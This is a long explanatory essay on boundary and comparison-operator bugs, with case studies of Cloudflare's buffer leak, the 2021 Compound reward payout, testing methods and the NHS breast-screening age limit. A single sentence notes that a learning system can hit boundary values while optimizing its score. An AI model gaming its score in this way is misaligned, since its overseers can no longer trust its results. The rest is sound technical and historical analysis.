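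*MSC21-C. Use robust loop termination conditions*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, recommends ending loops with comparisons such as `<` instead of tests for equality. A counter that starts at 1 and rises by 2 goes from 9 to 11, so a loop that stops only when the counter equals 10 will run past it. The rule allows an equality test if the counter moves by one and starts at or before the end value.

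Ragel's code moves `p` by one, so it almost fits the exception. But the institute's example compares before it adds, so a counter that starts at the end stops immediately. Ragel's code adds first, which is safe only if `p` starts before `pe`. Cloudflare's handler broke this unstated assumption at its boundary by returning with `p` equal to `pe`.

Cloudflare's engineers made the mistake, and Graham-Cumming was right to accept the blame, but the equality test made the consequences far worse. With `>=`, the parser would have stopped one place past the end of the buffer instead of reading on through memory. Programmers who are allowed to move the pointer will sometimes move it wrongly, which is a good reason for a code generator to use `>=`, even though `==` is correct when they follow the tool's rules.

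The stronger comparison would not have stopped the handler from leaving `p` one place too far along, and it might have hidden the mistake by removing its most visible effect. Cloudflare later added a check that `p < pe` before every read. If the check failed, the program stopped processing the page and logged an error, so the mistake would not be hidden.

Using `>=` or `<=` does not make every loop safe either. The institute's rule also describes a loop that runs while a counter is at most the largest number its type can hold. That condition is always true, so the loop never ends.

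### Attackers choose their inputs

In the exam example, the harm depended on how many candidates scored exactly 50. How often an input occurs in normal use is a poor guide to the harm when somebody can choose that input deliberately. Ordinary OpenSSH users had no reason to request a channel one past the end of the table, so the faulty check could go almost unnoticed. An attacker who had read the code would know which number to try, and could try it on every vulnerable server where they had an account.

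The Cloudflare rate of 1 in 3,300,000 likewise describes only accidental leaks. Someone who knew about the flaw could have requested one faulty page repeatedly. Cloudflare's engineers did this on a test site while reproducing the bug and checking the repair, and the page received 31,874 requests.

Cloudflare found no sign that an attacker had done the same. It searched a 1% sample of requests, kept from 8 February onwards, for vulnerable pages with more than 1,000 requests, and found only its own test pages. This is fairly good evidence against large-scale collection in the last ten days, but a patient attacker could have stayed below the limit. For the earlier months, the company had only hourly totals and crash records, from which it could detect a small attack less reliably.

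Attackers and defenders can now search for such values with much less effort. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The code reserved one number to mean "none", on the assumption that no count in a video would reach it. The mistake dated from 2003 and became a security flaw when the code was reorganised in 2010. Real videos stay far below the number, but someone can construct a file that reaches it. Human reviewers and automated tests with millions of random files had missed the flaw. The researchers thought it would be hard to turn it into a working attack.

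They also ran the model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. It found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine. The code checked the end of a range of numbers but not its start. This was usually harmless, but an attacker could combine it with another mistake to cause the crash. Defenders can run the same kind of search, and by May 2026 Cloudflare had used the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). A learning system can also find boundary values without an attacker, while optimizing its score.

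## The Compound payout of 2021

In September 2021, a faulty comparison took effect in Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service. Many ordinary users were already at the boundary value it mishandled, so they didn't have to look for it as an attacker would, and within hours some had collected rewards worth millions of dollars.

Compound runs on smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). They hold money and pay it out automatically, and anyone can read or call them. Users deposit one cryptocurrency to earn interest or to borrow another, and depositors receive cTokens as a record of their share. Compound also rewards both groups with its own token, COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code. According to OpenZeppelin (2020), a security company that audited the reward scheme, each currency has its own market, with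 a running index of how much COMP one unit has earned so far. Each user also has an index, set to the market's index when the contract last updated that user. The reward is the difference between the two, multiplied by the user's units. If the market's index rises from 1.00 to 1.03, a user with 200 units earns 6 COMP.

An electricity company calculates a bill the same way, by subtracting the last meter reading from the current one. Compound's mistake with rewards was equivalent to treating a new customer's missing last reading as 0. If the meter left the factory showing 1,000, the company would bill the customer for 1,000 units that nobody used.

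### A repair that introduced a second error

The contract can store only whole numbers, so it multiplies every index by 10^36 to keep the fractions. An index of 10^36 therefore represents 1, and every market should start at that value. Some markets had an index of 0 instead.

BlockSec's *[The Butterfly Effect] The Compound Security Incident Caused by a Bugfix* (2021) traces the zeros to an earlier bug. When COMP holders switched on rewards for a market, the contract set the market's index to 10^36 only if the index and the time of the last update were both 0. But the contract kept updating the time even in markets without rewards, so the time was no longer 0 and the index stayed at 0. The contract then tried to subtract a user's starting index of 10^36 from the market index of 0, and the calculation failed because the contract's numbers can't be negative.

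Tyler Loewen, a member of the Compound community, wrote a repair as part of a larger change called Proposal 62. In *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, Loewen (2021) explained that the proposal's main purpose was to set separate reward rates for borrowers and depositors. With a single rate, the reward for borrowing some currencies exceeded the interest, so people were being paid to borrow. To fix the bug, Loewen added a step that ran once, during the upgrade. This step, included in a comparison of the old and repaired code by GitHub user alexkroeger (2021), went through every market and changed any index of 0 to 10^36.

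The step did not touch the users' indices. Many of those were also 0, because the contract had copied the market's index each time somebody deposited or borrowed. A check in the reward calculation was supposed to correct them when the user next appeared. With simpler names, it reads:

```
if (userIndex == 0 && marketIndex > initialIndex) {
    userIndex = initialIndex;
}
growth = marketIndex - userIndex;
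reward = units * growth / 10^36;
```

For a user who had borrowed from one of these markets before the upgrade, the first condition is true because the user's index is 0. The second is false because the market's index is 10^36, which only equals the initial index. The contract therefore skips the correction and computes the user's growth as 10^36 − 0. With `>=`, it would have replaced the 0 with 10^36 and computed 10^36 − 10^36 = 0.

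| Market's index | User's index | Growth with `>` | Growth with `>=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^36 | 0 | 0.5 × 10^36 | 0.5 × 10^36 |
| 10^36 | 0 | 10^36 | 0 |
| 10^36 | 10^36 | 0 | 0 |

According to a comment under the line, the check covers the case where "users supplied tokens before the market's supply state index was ...", but it failed for those users. The intended rule was therefore written one line below the wrong operator, which makes this a coding slip and not a wrong specification. The contract has separate copies of the check for depositors and borrowers, and both had the wrong operator.

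### What one borrower received

A growth of 10^36 represents 1, so the contract credited affected users with one smallest unit of COMP for every smallest unit they held or owed. COMP and TrueUSD, an affected token worth about a dollar, both have 18 decimal places. Ignoring interest, a user with an old loan of 1,000 TrueUSD could therefore claim 1,000 COMP, when the correct reward was zero. At the price of about $319 given in Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform Mistakenly Sends $89 Million; CEO Begs Return* (2021), that COMP was worth about $319,000, on a debt of about $1,000.

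Depositors gained almost nothing from the same mistake. The contract counts deposits in cTokens, which have only eight decimal places, so the false growth was one ten-billionth of a COMP per cToken. A million cTokens would have earned about three cents. This explains why Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) describes Proposal 62 as letting "certain borrowers" claim too much, although both checks were wrong.

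BlockSec traces the error through the code for depositors and gives as an example a real payout of 4,466.54 COMP, worth about $1.4 million, to a user who held cTokens. A depositor would have needed about 45 trillion cTokens to receive that much, so an old loan of roughly 4,500 tokens is a far more likely source.

Stockhead's *‘Incredibly subtle’ Compound Finance coding flaw lets borrowers claim up to US$84m* (2021) reported that people who rushed to borrow after hearing the news could not benefit from the flaw. The contract calculates a user's reward before it adds the new loan or deposit. A newcomer's false growth was also 10^36, but the contract multiplied it by zero units and then stored the correct index. OpenZeppelin had examined this order of operations for depositors in 2020 and found that it stopped people from making a large deposit just to collect a reward they had not earned.

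### A starting value as a boundary value

The boundary value was the normal state of the affected Compound markets, whereas an exam mark of exactly 50 and the last day of a leap year are uncommon inputs. A market's index rises only while the market pays rewards, and these markets paid none. BlockSec lists six of them, for the currencies SAI, TrueUSD, MKR, SUSHI, AAVE and YFI. After the upgrade, their indices stood at exactly 10^36 and would have stayed there until COMP holders voted to start rewards. Everyone with an old loan in one of these markets met the conditions for a false payout.

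In a market without rewards, the index never leaves its starting value, though a programmer who expects an index to grow may assume that the two are equal only briefly. Any value that a program fills in before it has real data, such as a balance of zero or a default date, can also stay unchanged. If a rule compares a number with its starting value, the boundary case, where the two are equal, may be the most common one.

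Changing the starting value also changed which comparison was right. When 0 marks a market that nobody has set up, "greater than 0" correctly selects the markets in use. Once 10^36 is the first valid index, the test has to include it. If every market starts at 10^36 or above, as Loewen intended, the second condition with `>=` is always true, so deleting that condition would also have repaired the contract.

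Another weakness was the use of 0 both to mark a missing user index and as a number the contract could subtract. FFmpeg's programmers similarly reserved one ordinary number to mean "none". A separate yes-or-no entry showing whether each user had an index would have let the contract detect a missing one and stop before calculating with it.

Loewen had expanded the tests and run the new code on a test network for nearly a month, and wrote that everything was working as expected. Only a test with a user who had borrowed before the upgrade in a market that paid no rewards, and then returned after it, could have revealed the error. Several people had reviewed the change, including staff of Compound Labs, the company that first built Compound, but a wrong operator is easy to overlook under a comment that describes the right behaviour. Stockhead quoted Kurt Barry, a programmer, who described the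 error as two missing characters, one in each check.

### Seven days to change the code

COMP holders approved Proposal 62 by 729,781 votes to 0, and it took effect on 29 September 2021. According to Rekt's *Overcompensated*, an anonymous account of the incident, users could claim the false rewards from about 22:20 UTC. About three and a half hours later, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that users had taken about 168,000 of the contract's 280,000 COMP. One account claimed 91,000 COMP, according to Stockhead.

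Nobody could stop the payments immediately, because any change to the contract needed a review period, a vote and a waiting period, which together took seven days. *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain governance, explains that the final two-day wait after a successful vote is a security measure that gives users time to withdraw their money if they distrust a change. Compound had a "pause guardian" with emergency powers, but the powers that OpenZeppelin (2022) lists in a later audit cover actions such as borrowing and transfers, not claiming rewards.

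Compound Labs removed the claim function from its website, but users could still call the contract directly. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) notes this and gives Compound full marks for decentralisation on this point, because even the founders had no special power to intervene. That lack of power also made the loss larger, as a separate reserve kept sending COMP to the faulty contract. Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform’s Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* (2021) reported that another 202,472.5 COMP had been sent by 3 October.

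Within hours of the discovery, community member Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off all COMP rewards until someone found a proper solution. Other services had built COMP claims into their own transactions, which would then have failed. Some voters thought keeping these services running mattered more than the COMP still at risk, according to the Tally Newsletter, which covers such votes. The proposal won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October because it would have harmed those services. COMP holders approved Loewen's alternative, Proposal 64, by 1,037,107 to 0, and it took effect on 8 October.

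By then, replacing `>` with `>=` was not enough. The contract had already recorded false rewards that users had not yet claimed, and would have paid them even with the right operator. The repaired code that alexkroeger published, which matches the description of Proposal 64, also withholds COMP from anyone who had used the affected markets, without making the whole transaction fail. Proposal 65, which was meant to correct the records, listed how much each user had wrongly accrued and deducted it from what the contract still owed them. If a user had already claimed too much, the contract would record the difference as a debt but could not collect it.

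COMP holders later used the same voting system to choose a security auditor. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) reports that three companies submitted proposals and OpenZeppelin won. Its first full audit under the agreement took three people five weeks.

### Why the reported losses differ

Published figures for the loss range from $50 million to $160 million because they cover different things on different days, and the price of COMP was changing.

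| Date in 2021 | What the figure counts | COMP | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | claimed in the first hours | 168,000 | $50 million | The Block |
| 29 September | everything in the contract | 280,000 | $80 million | The Block |
| 1 October | everything in the contract | 280,000 | $89.3 million | Bloomberg |
| 4 October | the same, plus COMP from the reserve | 482,472.5 | $160 million | Bloomberg |
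| before the repair | claimed and not returned | 190,000 | $60 million | Tally Newsletter |
| 14 October | claimed and not returned | 200,000 | $60 million at $300 each | Compound Digest |

The rise from $80 million to $89.3 million is due entirely to price, since both figures refer to the same 280,000 tokens. The $160 million figure is slightly high for the day of the report. COMP had just fallen by about 4% to $316.14, making 482,472.5 tokens worth about $153 million, down from $159 million before the fall.

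By Compound's count of 14 October, users had returned about 163,000 COMP, 130,000 remained unclaimed in the contract, and about 200,000 were still outstanding. These add up to 493,000, a little more than Bloomberg's total, probably because of rounding and further transfers from the reserve. The 200,000 COMP still outstanding is the best measure of the lasting loss. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* puts the loss at $50 million, which happens to match the value of the claims in the first few hours.

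The tokens were meant for future rewards, and none came from users' deposits. Their early release diluted the holdings of other COMP owners. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) reported that COMP's price nevertheless stayed around $300.

### Were the claimants entitled to the tokens?

The claimants had followed the contract's rules. CoinDesk's *Compound Founder Says $80M Bug Presents ‘Moral Dilemma’ for DeFi Users* (2021) noted that claiming required no knowledge of the bug, so some people may have asked for a small reward and received millions. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, asked them to keep 10% of the tokens and return the rest. Otherwise, he wrote, "it's being reported as income to the IRS". *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) reported that he apologised two hours later. One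 user replied that he had been about to return the money but would now keep it because of the threat.

Those who wanted to keep the tokens could appeal to the principle that "code is law". *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) explains it as the idea that a contract's public code prevails in any dispute, so unexpected behaviour counts as a feature and not an error. The best argument for applying it here is fairness. People who use a smart contract accept that a bug may cost them their savings, with no bank to reverse the payment. If they have to bear those losses, the developers can't appeal to what they meant the code to do when users gain from a bug. COMP holders could also read the new code before the vote, and nobody voted against it.

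On the other side, Leshner called the payout "a bank error in a couple people's favor". A bank can usually recover such a payment even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Dharmapala and Garoupa, in *The Law of Restitution for Mistaken Payments*, treat mistaken payments as the core example of restitution, the branch of law that deals with returning gains. One exception protects recipients who were owed the money and didn't know about the mistake. *The Costs of Mistakes*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, discusses a case in which Citibank sent almost a billion dollars by mistake in August 2020 and a New York court applied this exception to let the recipients keep it. The recipients were lenders whose loans were not yet due, and an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. Compound's borrowers had no such loans to recover, so they could rely on the exception only if the faulty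 code itself made the COMP theirs, which is in dispute.

The text of Proposal 62 supports a better argument for returning the tokens, because it doesn't depend on comparing Compound to a bank. COMP holders had voted on Loewen's explanation as well as the code, and one of the bugs it listed was that the contract had paid rewards for periods before anyone set a reward rate. The rate was zero in the six affected markets, so the false payouts were the kind that voters had approved a change to prevent. If the vote gave the code its authority, it presumably gave the explanation some authority too.

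"Code is law" also gives odd results once the code changes. A borrower who claimed on 29 September would own the windfall, while another with an identical loan who waited until 9 October would have no right to it. Someone who thinks the deployed code decides who owns the windfall would presumably also have to accept the debts recorded under Proposal 65, since they come from the same contract and voting system.

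The case for returning the money is therefore stronger, especially for people who claimed it after the error became public. Those who claimed it in the first hours and spent it in good faith have a better case for keeping some of it. Under Dharmapala and Garoupa's model, recipients should return everything when only one side is harmed and part of it when both sides are. Having to repay everything could harm a recipient who had already sold the tokens and owed tax on them.

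Any right to the money would have been hard to enforce. A Compound Labs representative told CoinDesk that the company had no clear basis for legal action, since it was now just another member of the community. Users still returned about 45% of what they had claimed. Some no doubt thought they should, but fear of being identified may also have played a part, since many had accounts at exchanges that had their names on record.

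*Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) discusses the legal scholar Laurence Diver's argument that code, unlike law, has neither a process that makes it legitimate beforehand nor a way to put things right afterwards. Compound's votes were a version of such a process, but it had almost no way to correct mistakes. A reader named Steve made a similar point about another faulty contract in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Smart Contract Bug Results in $31 Million Loss* (2021). He blamed the lack of any procedure for judging mistakes more than the authority of the code. The Tally Newsletter suggested spelling out users' rights and responsibilities in advance. A single sentence obliging Compound's users to return rewards paid in error would have mostly settled the question of whether they could keep them before anyone claimed a token.

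## How well testing finds boundary mistakes

Loewen's tests of the Compound repair missed the boundary case. Boundary value analysis is a standard method for finding such cases. The tester uses the specification to divide inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tests at, just below and just above each boundary between groups. In the exam, marks from 0 to 49 should fail and marks from 50 to 100 should pass, so the tester tries 49, 50 and 51. A careful tester also tries the ends of the scale, 0 and 100, and the impossible marks −1 and 101.

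### Three tests for six operators

Most programming languages have six comparison operators, including `==` for "equal to" and `!=` for "not equal to". Each gives a different pattern of results for the three marks:

| Comparison | 49 | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `score > 50` | false | false | true |
| `score >= 50` | false | true | true |
| `score < 50` | true | false | false |
| `score <= 50` | true | true | false |
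| `score == 50` | false | true | false |
| `score != 50` | true | false | true |

Three tests are therefore enough to work out which operator the program uses. They also expose nearly every wrong number. For example, `score >= 49` passes all three marks and `score >= 52` fails all three. If marks are whole numbers, the only wrong comparison that gives the right result on all three tests is `score != 49`, which fails candidates with exactly 49 and passes everyone else. A fourth test at 0 exposes it.

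Only the test at 50 distinguishes `>` from `>=`. A tester who picks one typical mark from each group, say 30 and 70, gets a fail and a pass with either operator. In *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis*, Zhao, Lyu and Min found this method, called partition testing, relatively ineffective against small shifts in a boundary. The test value just below the boundary depends on the smallest step between inputs. If the examiners award half marks, the tester needs 49.5, because a test at 49 does not expose the mistaken condition `score > 49`.

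Glenford Myers described boundary value analysis informally in 1979, and warned that it takes some creativity and can't be reduced to a recipe. A year later, Lee White and Edward Cohen gave the idea a mathematical basis, which they called domain testing. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2022) explains that the method selects inputs exactly on a boundary and slightly off it. White and Cohen assumed that inputs vary continuously and that boundaries are straight.

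A tester can check a rule with two inputs using very few tests if the rule's boundary is a straight line. Suppose candidates sit two papers and pass if their marks add up to at least 100. On a graph with one paper's marks on each axis, the boundary is the line from (0, 100) to (100, 0). The tester tries both ends of the line, which should pass, and a point just below its middle, (50, 49), which should fail.

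If the program gets all three right and its own boundary is also a straight line, the mark it requires on the second paper is never too high and never as much as two marks too low. It is never too high because both ends pass. In the middle it is less than one mark too low, because 49 fails. The error in the middle of a straight line is the average of the errors at the ends, so each end is less than two marks too low. This guarantee doesn't hold for a rule with exceptions, such as the one in the Zune loop, where the boundary moved in leap years.

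### Planting mistakes to check the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests finds small mistakes. Richard Lipton proposed it in a student paper in 1971. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=`, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests detect an altered copy, or mutant, if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants the tests detect.

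The correct grading rule, `score >= 50`, has five mutants with a different operator. Tests at 30 and 70 detect four of them, for a mutation score of 80%, but miss the boundary mistake, `score > 50`. Adding a test at 50 raises the mutation score to 100%.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. For example, if marks are always whole numbers, changing `score >= 50` to `score > 49` has no effect. A person often has to look through the undetected mutants to decide which are harmless and which reveal a missing test.

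Small planted mistakes are a good substitute for real ones only if real mistakes are also small. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program that is correct or close to it. The assumption fits OpenSSH's channel check, which was one character away from correct, but it doesn't cover a programmer who has misunderstood the task.

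### Reid's study of avionics code

In *Software Component Testing*, Stuart Reid (1997) compared several ways of choosing tests, using real faults from an aircraft system of about 20,000 lines. For each known fault, he worked out every input that would make the module fail and every input that each method allowed a tester to choose. From the overlap he calculated the probability that the method would find the fault. He did not ask people to test the code because their skill would have affected the results.

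If a program checks `score > 50` when it should check `score >= 50`, only a test at 50 exposes the mistake. Partition testing lets the tester choose any of the 51 marks from 50 to 100, so a mark chosen at random has about a 2% chance of finding it. Boundary value analysis always finds it because it requires a test at 50.

| Method | Average probability of finding a fault | Average tests per module |
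|---|---|---|
| Boundary value analysis | 0.79 | 13.6 |
| Partition testing | 0.33 | 7.6 |
| Random inputs | about 0.33 | 8 |
| Random inputs | about 0.79 | about 50,000 |

A random mark has a 1 in 101 chance of exposing the exam mistake, so about 157 random marks give a 79% chance of finding it. The exam has only 101 possible inputs, but a module that accepts millions of numbers can easily need tens of thousands of random tests.

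Hamlet and Taylor (1990) found in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that dividing the inputs into groups added little to random testing. In Reid's figures, too, eight random tests do as well as partition testing, and the large improvement comes from testing the edges of the groups.

A second analysis used the smallest set of tests that satisfied each method, and left out three faults that the original tests missed only because of wrong settings in the test software. Boundary value analysis scored 0.75 and partition testing 0.16. None of the five methods based on the structure of the code scored above 0.17, including the one required for safety-critical avionics software. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the code-based methods, because the developers had already run tests covering every branch of the code, so the faults that such tests find most easily were probably gone.

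Reid studied only one system and did not measure how much effort each method took. Even boundary value analysis would never have found some of the faults. Still, the difference between 0.79 and 0.33 is large enough to make boundary value analysis the best choice for similar code, particularly as it needed only about six more tests per module.

Human testers may not achieve these figures. Roper, Wood and Miller, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, had 47 students look for faults in small C programs by reading the code, by testing partitions and boundaries, or by covering its branches. The three approaches were broadly similar in effectiveness. Reid calculated what a method can find if the tester applies it perfectly, whereas students have to identify the boundaries themselves and then notice that an output is wrong.

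### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Sellik and colleagues built a neural network that, if it were reliable, would save testers from choosing inputs. Nobody had collected enough real mistakes to train it on, so the researchers used mutation to make them. They took 836,380 Java methods (named blocks of code) that contained a comparison, assumed these were correct, and changed one comparison in a copy of each. The originals and copies made up about 1.6 million examples, half of them faulty.

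The best model reached 85% precision and 84% recall on test data with the same even split of faulty and sound methods. Real code has far fewer faulty methods than sound ones. When the test data had ten sound methods for every faulty one, recall stayed the same but precision dropped to 36%.

The model was no worse at telling the two apart. Its results on the even split imply that it flags about 85% of faulty methods and 15% of sound ones. As the number of sound methods grows, so does the number of false alarms:

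| Sound methods for every 100 faulty ones | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 85 | 147 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 85 | 1,470 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 85 | 14,700 | 0.6% |

The second row nearly matches the measured 36%, so the share of faulty methods, or base rate, explains the whole drop. The last two rows assume that the model's error rates stay the same. Nobody knows the true ratio in working software, but ten to one is probably optimistic. Training the model on uneven data brought its precision back to 83% but halved its recall to 42%.

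Sellik and colleagues tested the model on the 41 real bugs by pairing each faulty method with its corrected version. The model flagged 19 of the faulty methods and 15 of the corrected ones, a difference that could easily be luck. The split was again even, so base rates do not explain the poor results. A more likely explanation is that real mistakes differ from planted ones, as the researchers warned. A programmer has usually read a real mistake and thought it looked right, while a random change may land where the correct operator is obvious. The version trained on uneven data raised no false alarms on this set, but it found only three of the 41 bugs.

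Adyen's developers had already reviewed and tested the code, so there were probably few such mistakes left to find. But they agreed that seven of the 36 flagged methods needed tidying. Three of the seven contained unexplained limits, such as a comparison with 256, which came from a business rule.

### Language models and tests from specifications

Language models also make boundary mistakes when they write programs. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model DeepSeek-R1 80 problems from 2024 programming contests and submitted its programs to websites that judge them automatically. The websites accepted five. Boundary errors made up 15.5% of the errors in the rejected programs, second to faulty design at 28.6%.

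The researchers then identified what was wrong with each program and guided the model through several rounds of repair. If that failed, they gave it more information about the problem and had it start again. These steps raised the number of accepted programs to 46. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and newer models are much stronger. But the contest setting also helped, because the organisers had already prepared tests with correct answers.

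Testers have a similar advantage when looking for security flaws. The Anthropic model that found the old flaw in FFmpeg could look for crashes and corrupted memory, which are faults in almost any program. The same search would miss a wrong pass mark, because that mistake doesn't crash the program or corrupt its memory.

A tool can derive both test inputs and expected answers from a precise specification. *DSpec2Test* (Pinto, Faria and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool for Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs. The paper's example program takes a non-empty list and a position. It returns the entry at that position, −1 if the position is below 0, or 1 if the position is past the end.

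The tool splits the specification into cases. Each of the three statements can apply or not, which gives eight combinations. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions) rules out five as impossible, leaving three cases: a position below the range, above it or inside it. The tool then adds tests at the edges of each case, such as position 0 and the last valid position. The lower edge of the "above" case is a position equal to the length of the list, the same value that OpenSSH wrongly accepted. The solver then finds concrete inputs and, where the specification allows only one result, the expected output.

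Pinto and colleagues tried the tool on 131 mutants of small programs and compared it with an existing tool that derives tests from the code:

| | Mutants detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the specification | 123 | 93.9% |
| Tests from the code | 108 | 82.4% |
| Both sets together | 125 | 95.4% |

The new tool generated about four times as many tests, which partly explains its lead. But the extra tests were often redundant, and for 52% of the mutants it detected through a failed test, the first test was enough. The results are good evidence that specifications help, at least for small programs with correct specifications.

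The solver can also choose an input that is too simple. In another of their examples, a program should find the last occurrence of a number in a sorted list. The solver picks a list with one entry, where the first and last occurrences are the same, so a program that always looks at the first entry passes. Searching for 5 in a list such as 5, 5, 6 would reveal the mistake. The tests at 30 and 70 have the same weakness, because the right and wrong rules give the same result for both marks.

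### Where the expected answer comes from

A test needs both an input and a source for the correct result, which testers call a test oracle. If the exam regulations set the pass mark at 50, testing a score of 50 exposes the mistake in `score > 50`. But if somebody mistakenly wrote "more than 50 marks" in the regulations, the tester will expect 50 to fail, and the faulty program will pass the test.

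Mutation testing doesn't reveal this error. If the expected results are a fail for 49 and 50 and a pass for 51, the tests detect all five operator mutants of `score > 50`, for a mutation score of 100%. One of those mutants is `score >= 50`, the rule the examiners wanted. A generator that works from the regulations would produce the same wrong answers, since it also treats the specification as correct.

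An alternative is to look for a program's boundaries without first deciding where they should be. Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, distinguish the boundaries that people expect from the ones a program actually has. Their method compares neighbouring inputs and looks for places where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. For two inputs *a* and *b*, it calculates:

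(difference between the outputs for *a* and *b*) ÷ (difference between *a* and *b*)

On the faulty grading program, a suitable version would report the pair 50 and 51, where the result changes from fail to pass. A person can then ask the examiners whether the change belongs there. Whether a tool finds this boundary depends on how it measures the difference between outputs. The researchers' 2022 tool compares only the lengths of the outputs, so it would miss the boundary because "fail" and "pass" both have four letters.

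In 2020, Dobslaw and colleagues explored the date library of the programming language Julia, whose stated maximum date is more than 252 trillion years away. The library still gave sensible dates for 280 days past that maximum, then returned nonsense on the 281st. This mismatch alone doesn't show whether the developers should correct the stated maximum or make the library reject later dates. The researchers had not yet asked the developers which behaviour they intended.

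The 2022 study by Dobslaw and colleagues turns this into five possible responses to a boundary that the tool reports:

| Response | Situation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | the boundary is unimportant, or already correct, specified and tested | nothing |
| Extend tests | the behaviour is correct and specified, but poorly tested | tests |
| Debug | the specification is right and the code departs from it | code and tests |
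| Clarify | people intended the behaviour, but the specification doesn't state it | specification and tests |
| Refine | the behaviour is unwanted, and the specification is wrong or incomplete | specification, code and tests |

The response to a coding slip is "debug". The response to a wrong specification is "refine", which also applies to an undecided case if the examiners reject what the program does. If they approve of it, they only need to clarify the regulations.

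One program in the study classifies people by body mass index, their weight divided by the square of their height. For someone 1 cm tall, its output changes from "underweight" to "severely obese" when the weight rises from 0 to 1 kg. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody had specified which heights the program should accept. A tester working from the specification would have had little reason to try this input.

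A person still has to judge what the tool finds. It reported 58 boundaries in a widely copied function that turns a number of bytes into text such as "1.0 MB". The researchers considered 21 expected, four unexpected and the other 33 of doubtful value to a tester. The function also had a known rounding fault, and the researchers were not sure that a tester would recognise it even when shown the affected boundaries.

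A tester who shares the examiners' mistaken wording could check the pair 50 and 51 and approve it. Testing at the boundary helps most when nobody has thought about the boundary, because it gives the tester a specific case to ask about. The tester can't write down an expected result until somebody with authority over the rule answers, which was the problem with the upper age limit for breast screening in England.

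## NHS breast screening: an upper age limit nobody had defined

England's National Health Service (NHS) began inviting women for breast screening in 1988, and for 25 years nobody wrote down exactly when the invitations should stop. The programme was originally for women aged 50 to 64, and in 2000 a government plan raised the upper age to 70. "To 70" can mean until a woman's 70th birthday, the end of the year in which she turns 70, or the day before she turns 71.

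On 2 May 2018, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that the programme had suffered a "computer algorithm failure". *Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), the House of Commons record of the debate, records his estimate that 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had missed their final invitation since 2009, and that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. He ordered an inquiry.

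Seven months later, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that the software had broadly worked as designed and was stopping invitations at the same point it always had. But in November 2013 officials had issued a document that set a later limit, apparently by accident, and nobody had noticed that the software didn't follow it.

### Two ways to count a woman's age

The software used birth-year age, which is the current year minus the year of birth. People normally use birthday age, which goes up on the birthday itself. Each year, a woman's birthday age is one lower than her birth-year age until her birthday, when the two become equal.

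The software selected women by year of birth, which suited the way the programme worked. Screening units, many of which use mobile vans, return to each area about every three years and usually invite all the eligible women registered with a local family doctor (GP) in one batch.

Consider a woman born in November 1947 whose area has its turn early in 1997 and every three years after that:

| Early in | Birth-year age | Birthday age | Does the software invite her? |
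|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 50 | 49 | yes |
| 2000 | 53 | 52 | yes |
| … | | | |
| 2012 | 65 | 64 | yes |
| 2015 | 68 | 67 | yes |
| 2018 | 71 | 70 | no |

The 2013 document required units to invite women again within 36 months of their last screening until they turned 71. This woman didn't turn 71 until November 2018, so she should have had another invitation early that year. A woman born in January 1947 and screened in February 2015 would not have been due one, because by February 2018 she was already 71 by either count.

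The AgeX trial team at the University of Oxford, which studies screening at older and younger ages, worked out what share of women the difference affects. Areas are at different points in their three-year cycles, so about a third of women get their last invitation in the year they turn 68, a third in the year they turn 69 and a third in the year they turn 70. Women who turn 69 or 70 that year will be at least 71 by either count three years later. About half of those who turn 68 are still 67 when the invitation comes, so they are still 70 three years later. The difference therefore affects about a sixth of women (1/3 × 1/2).

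This fraction may explain most of the figure that Hunt announced. Hawkes reported in *Breast cancer screening error* that 350,000 women a year should have been invited, and that about 50,000 too few were invited each year for nine years. That is one in seven, close to the shortfall that the software's definition of age would produce without any fault. The shortfall was also hard to see locally because, spread over 79 screening units, it came to about a dozen women a week in each.

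Hawkes mentioned a suggestion that somebody had set the cut-off at 70 when it should have been 71. Changing the number, as one would to fix an ordinary off-by-one error, would not have helped. If the software had invited women up to a birth-year age of 71, it would have invited both the woman born in November 1947 and her neighbour, who was already 71. They were born in the same year, so no threshold or comparison operator can separate them by birth-year age.

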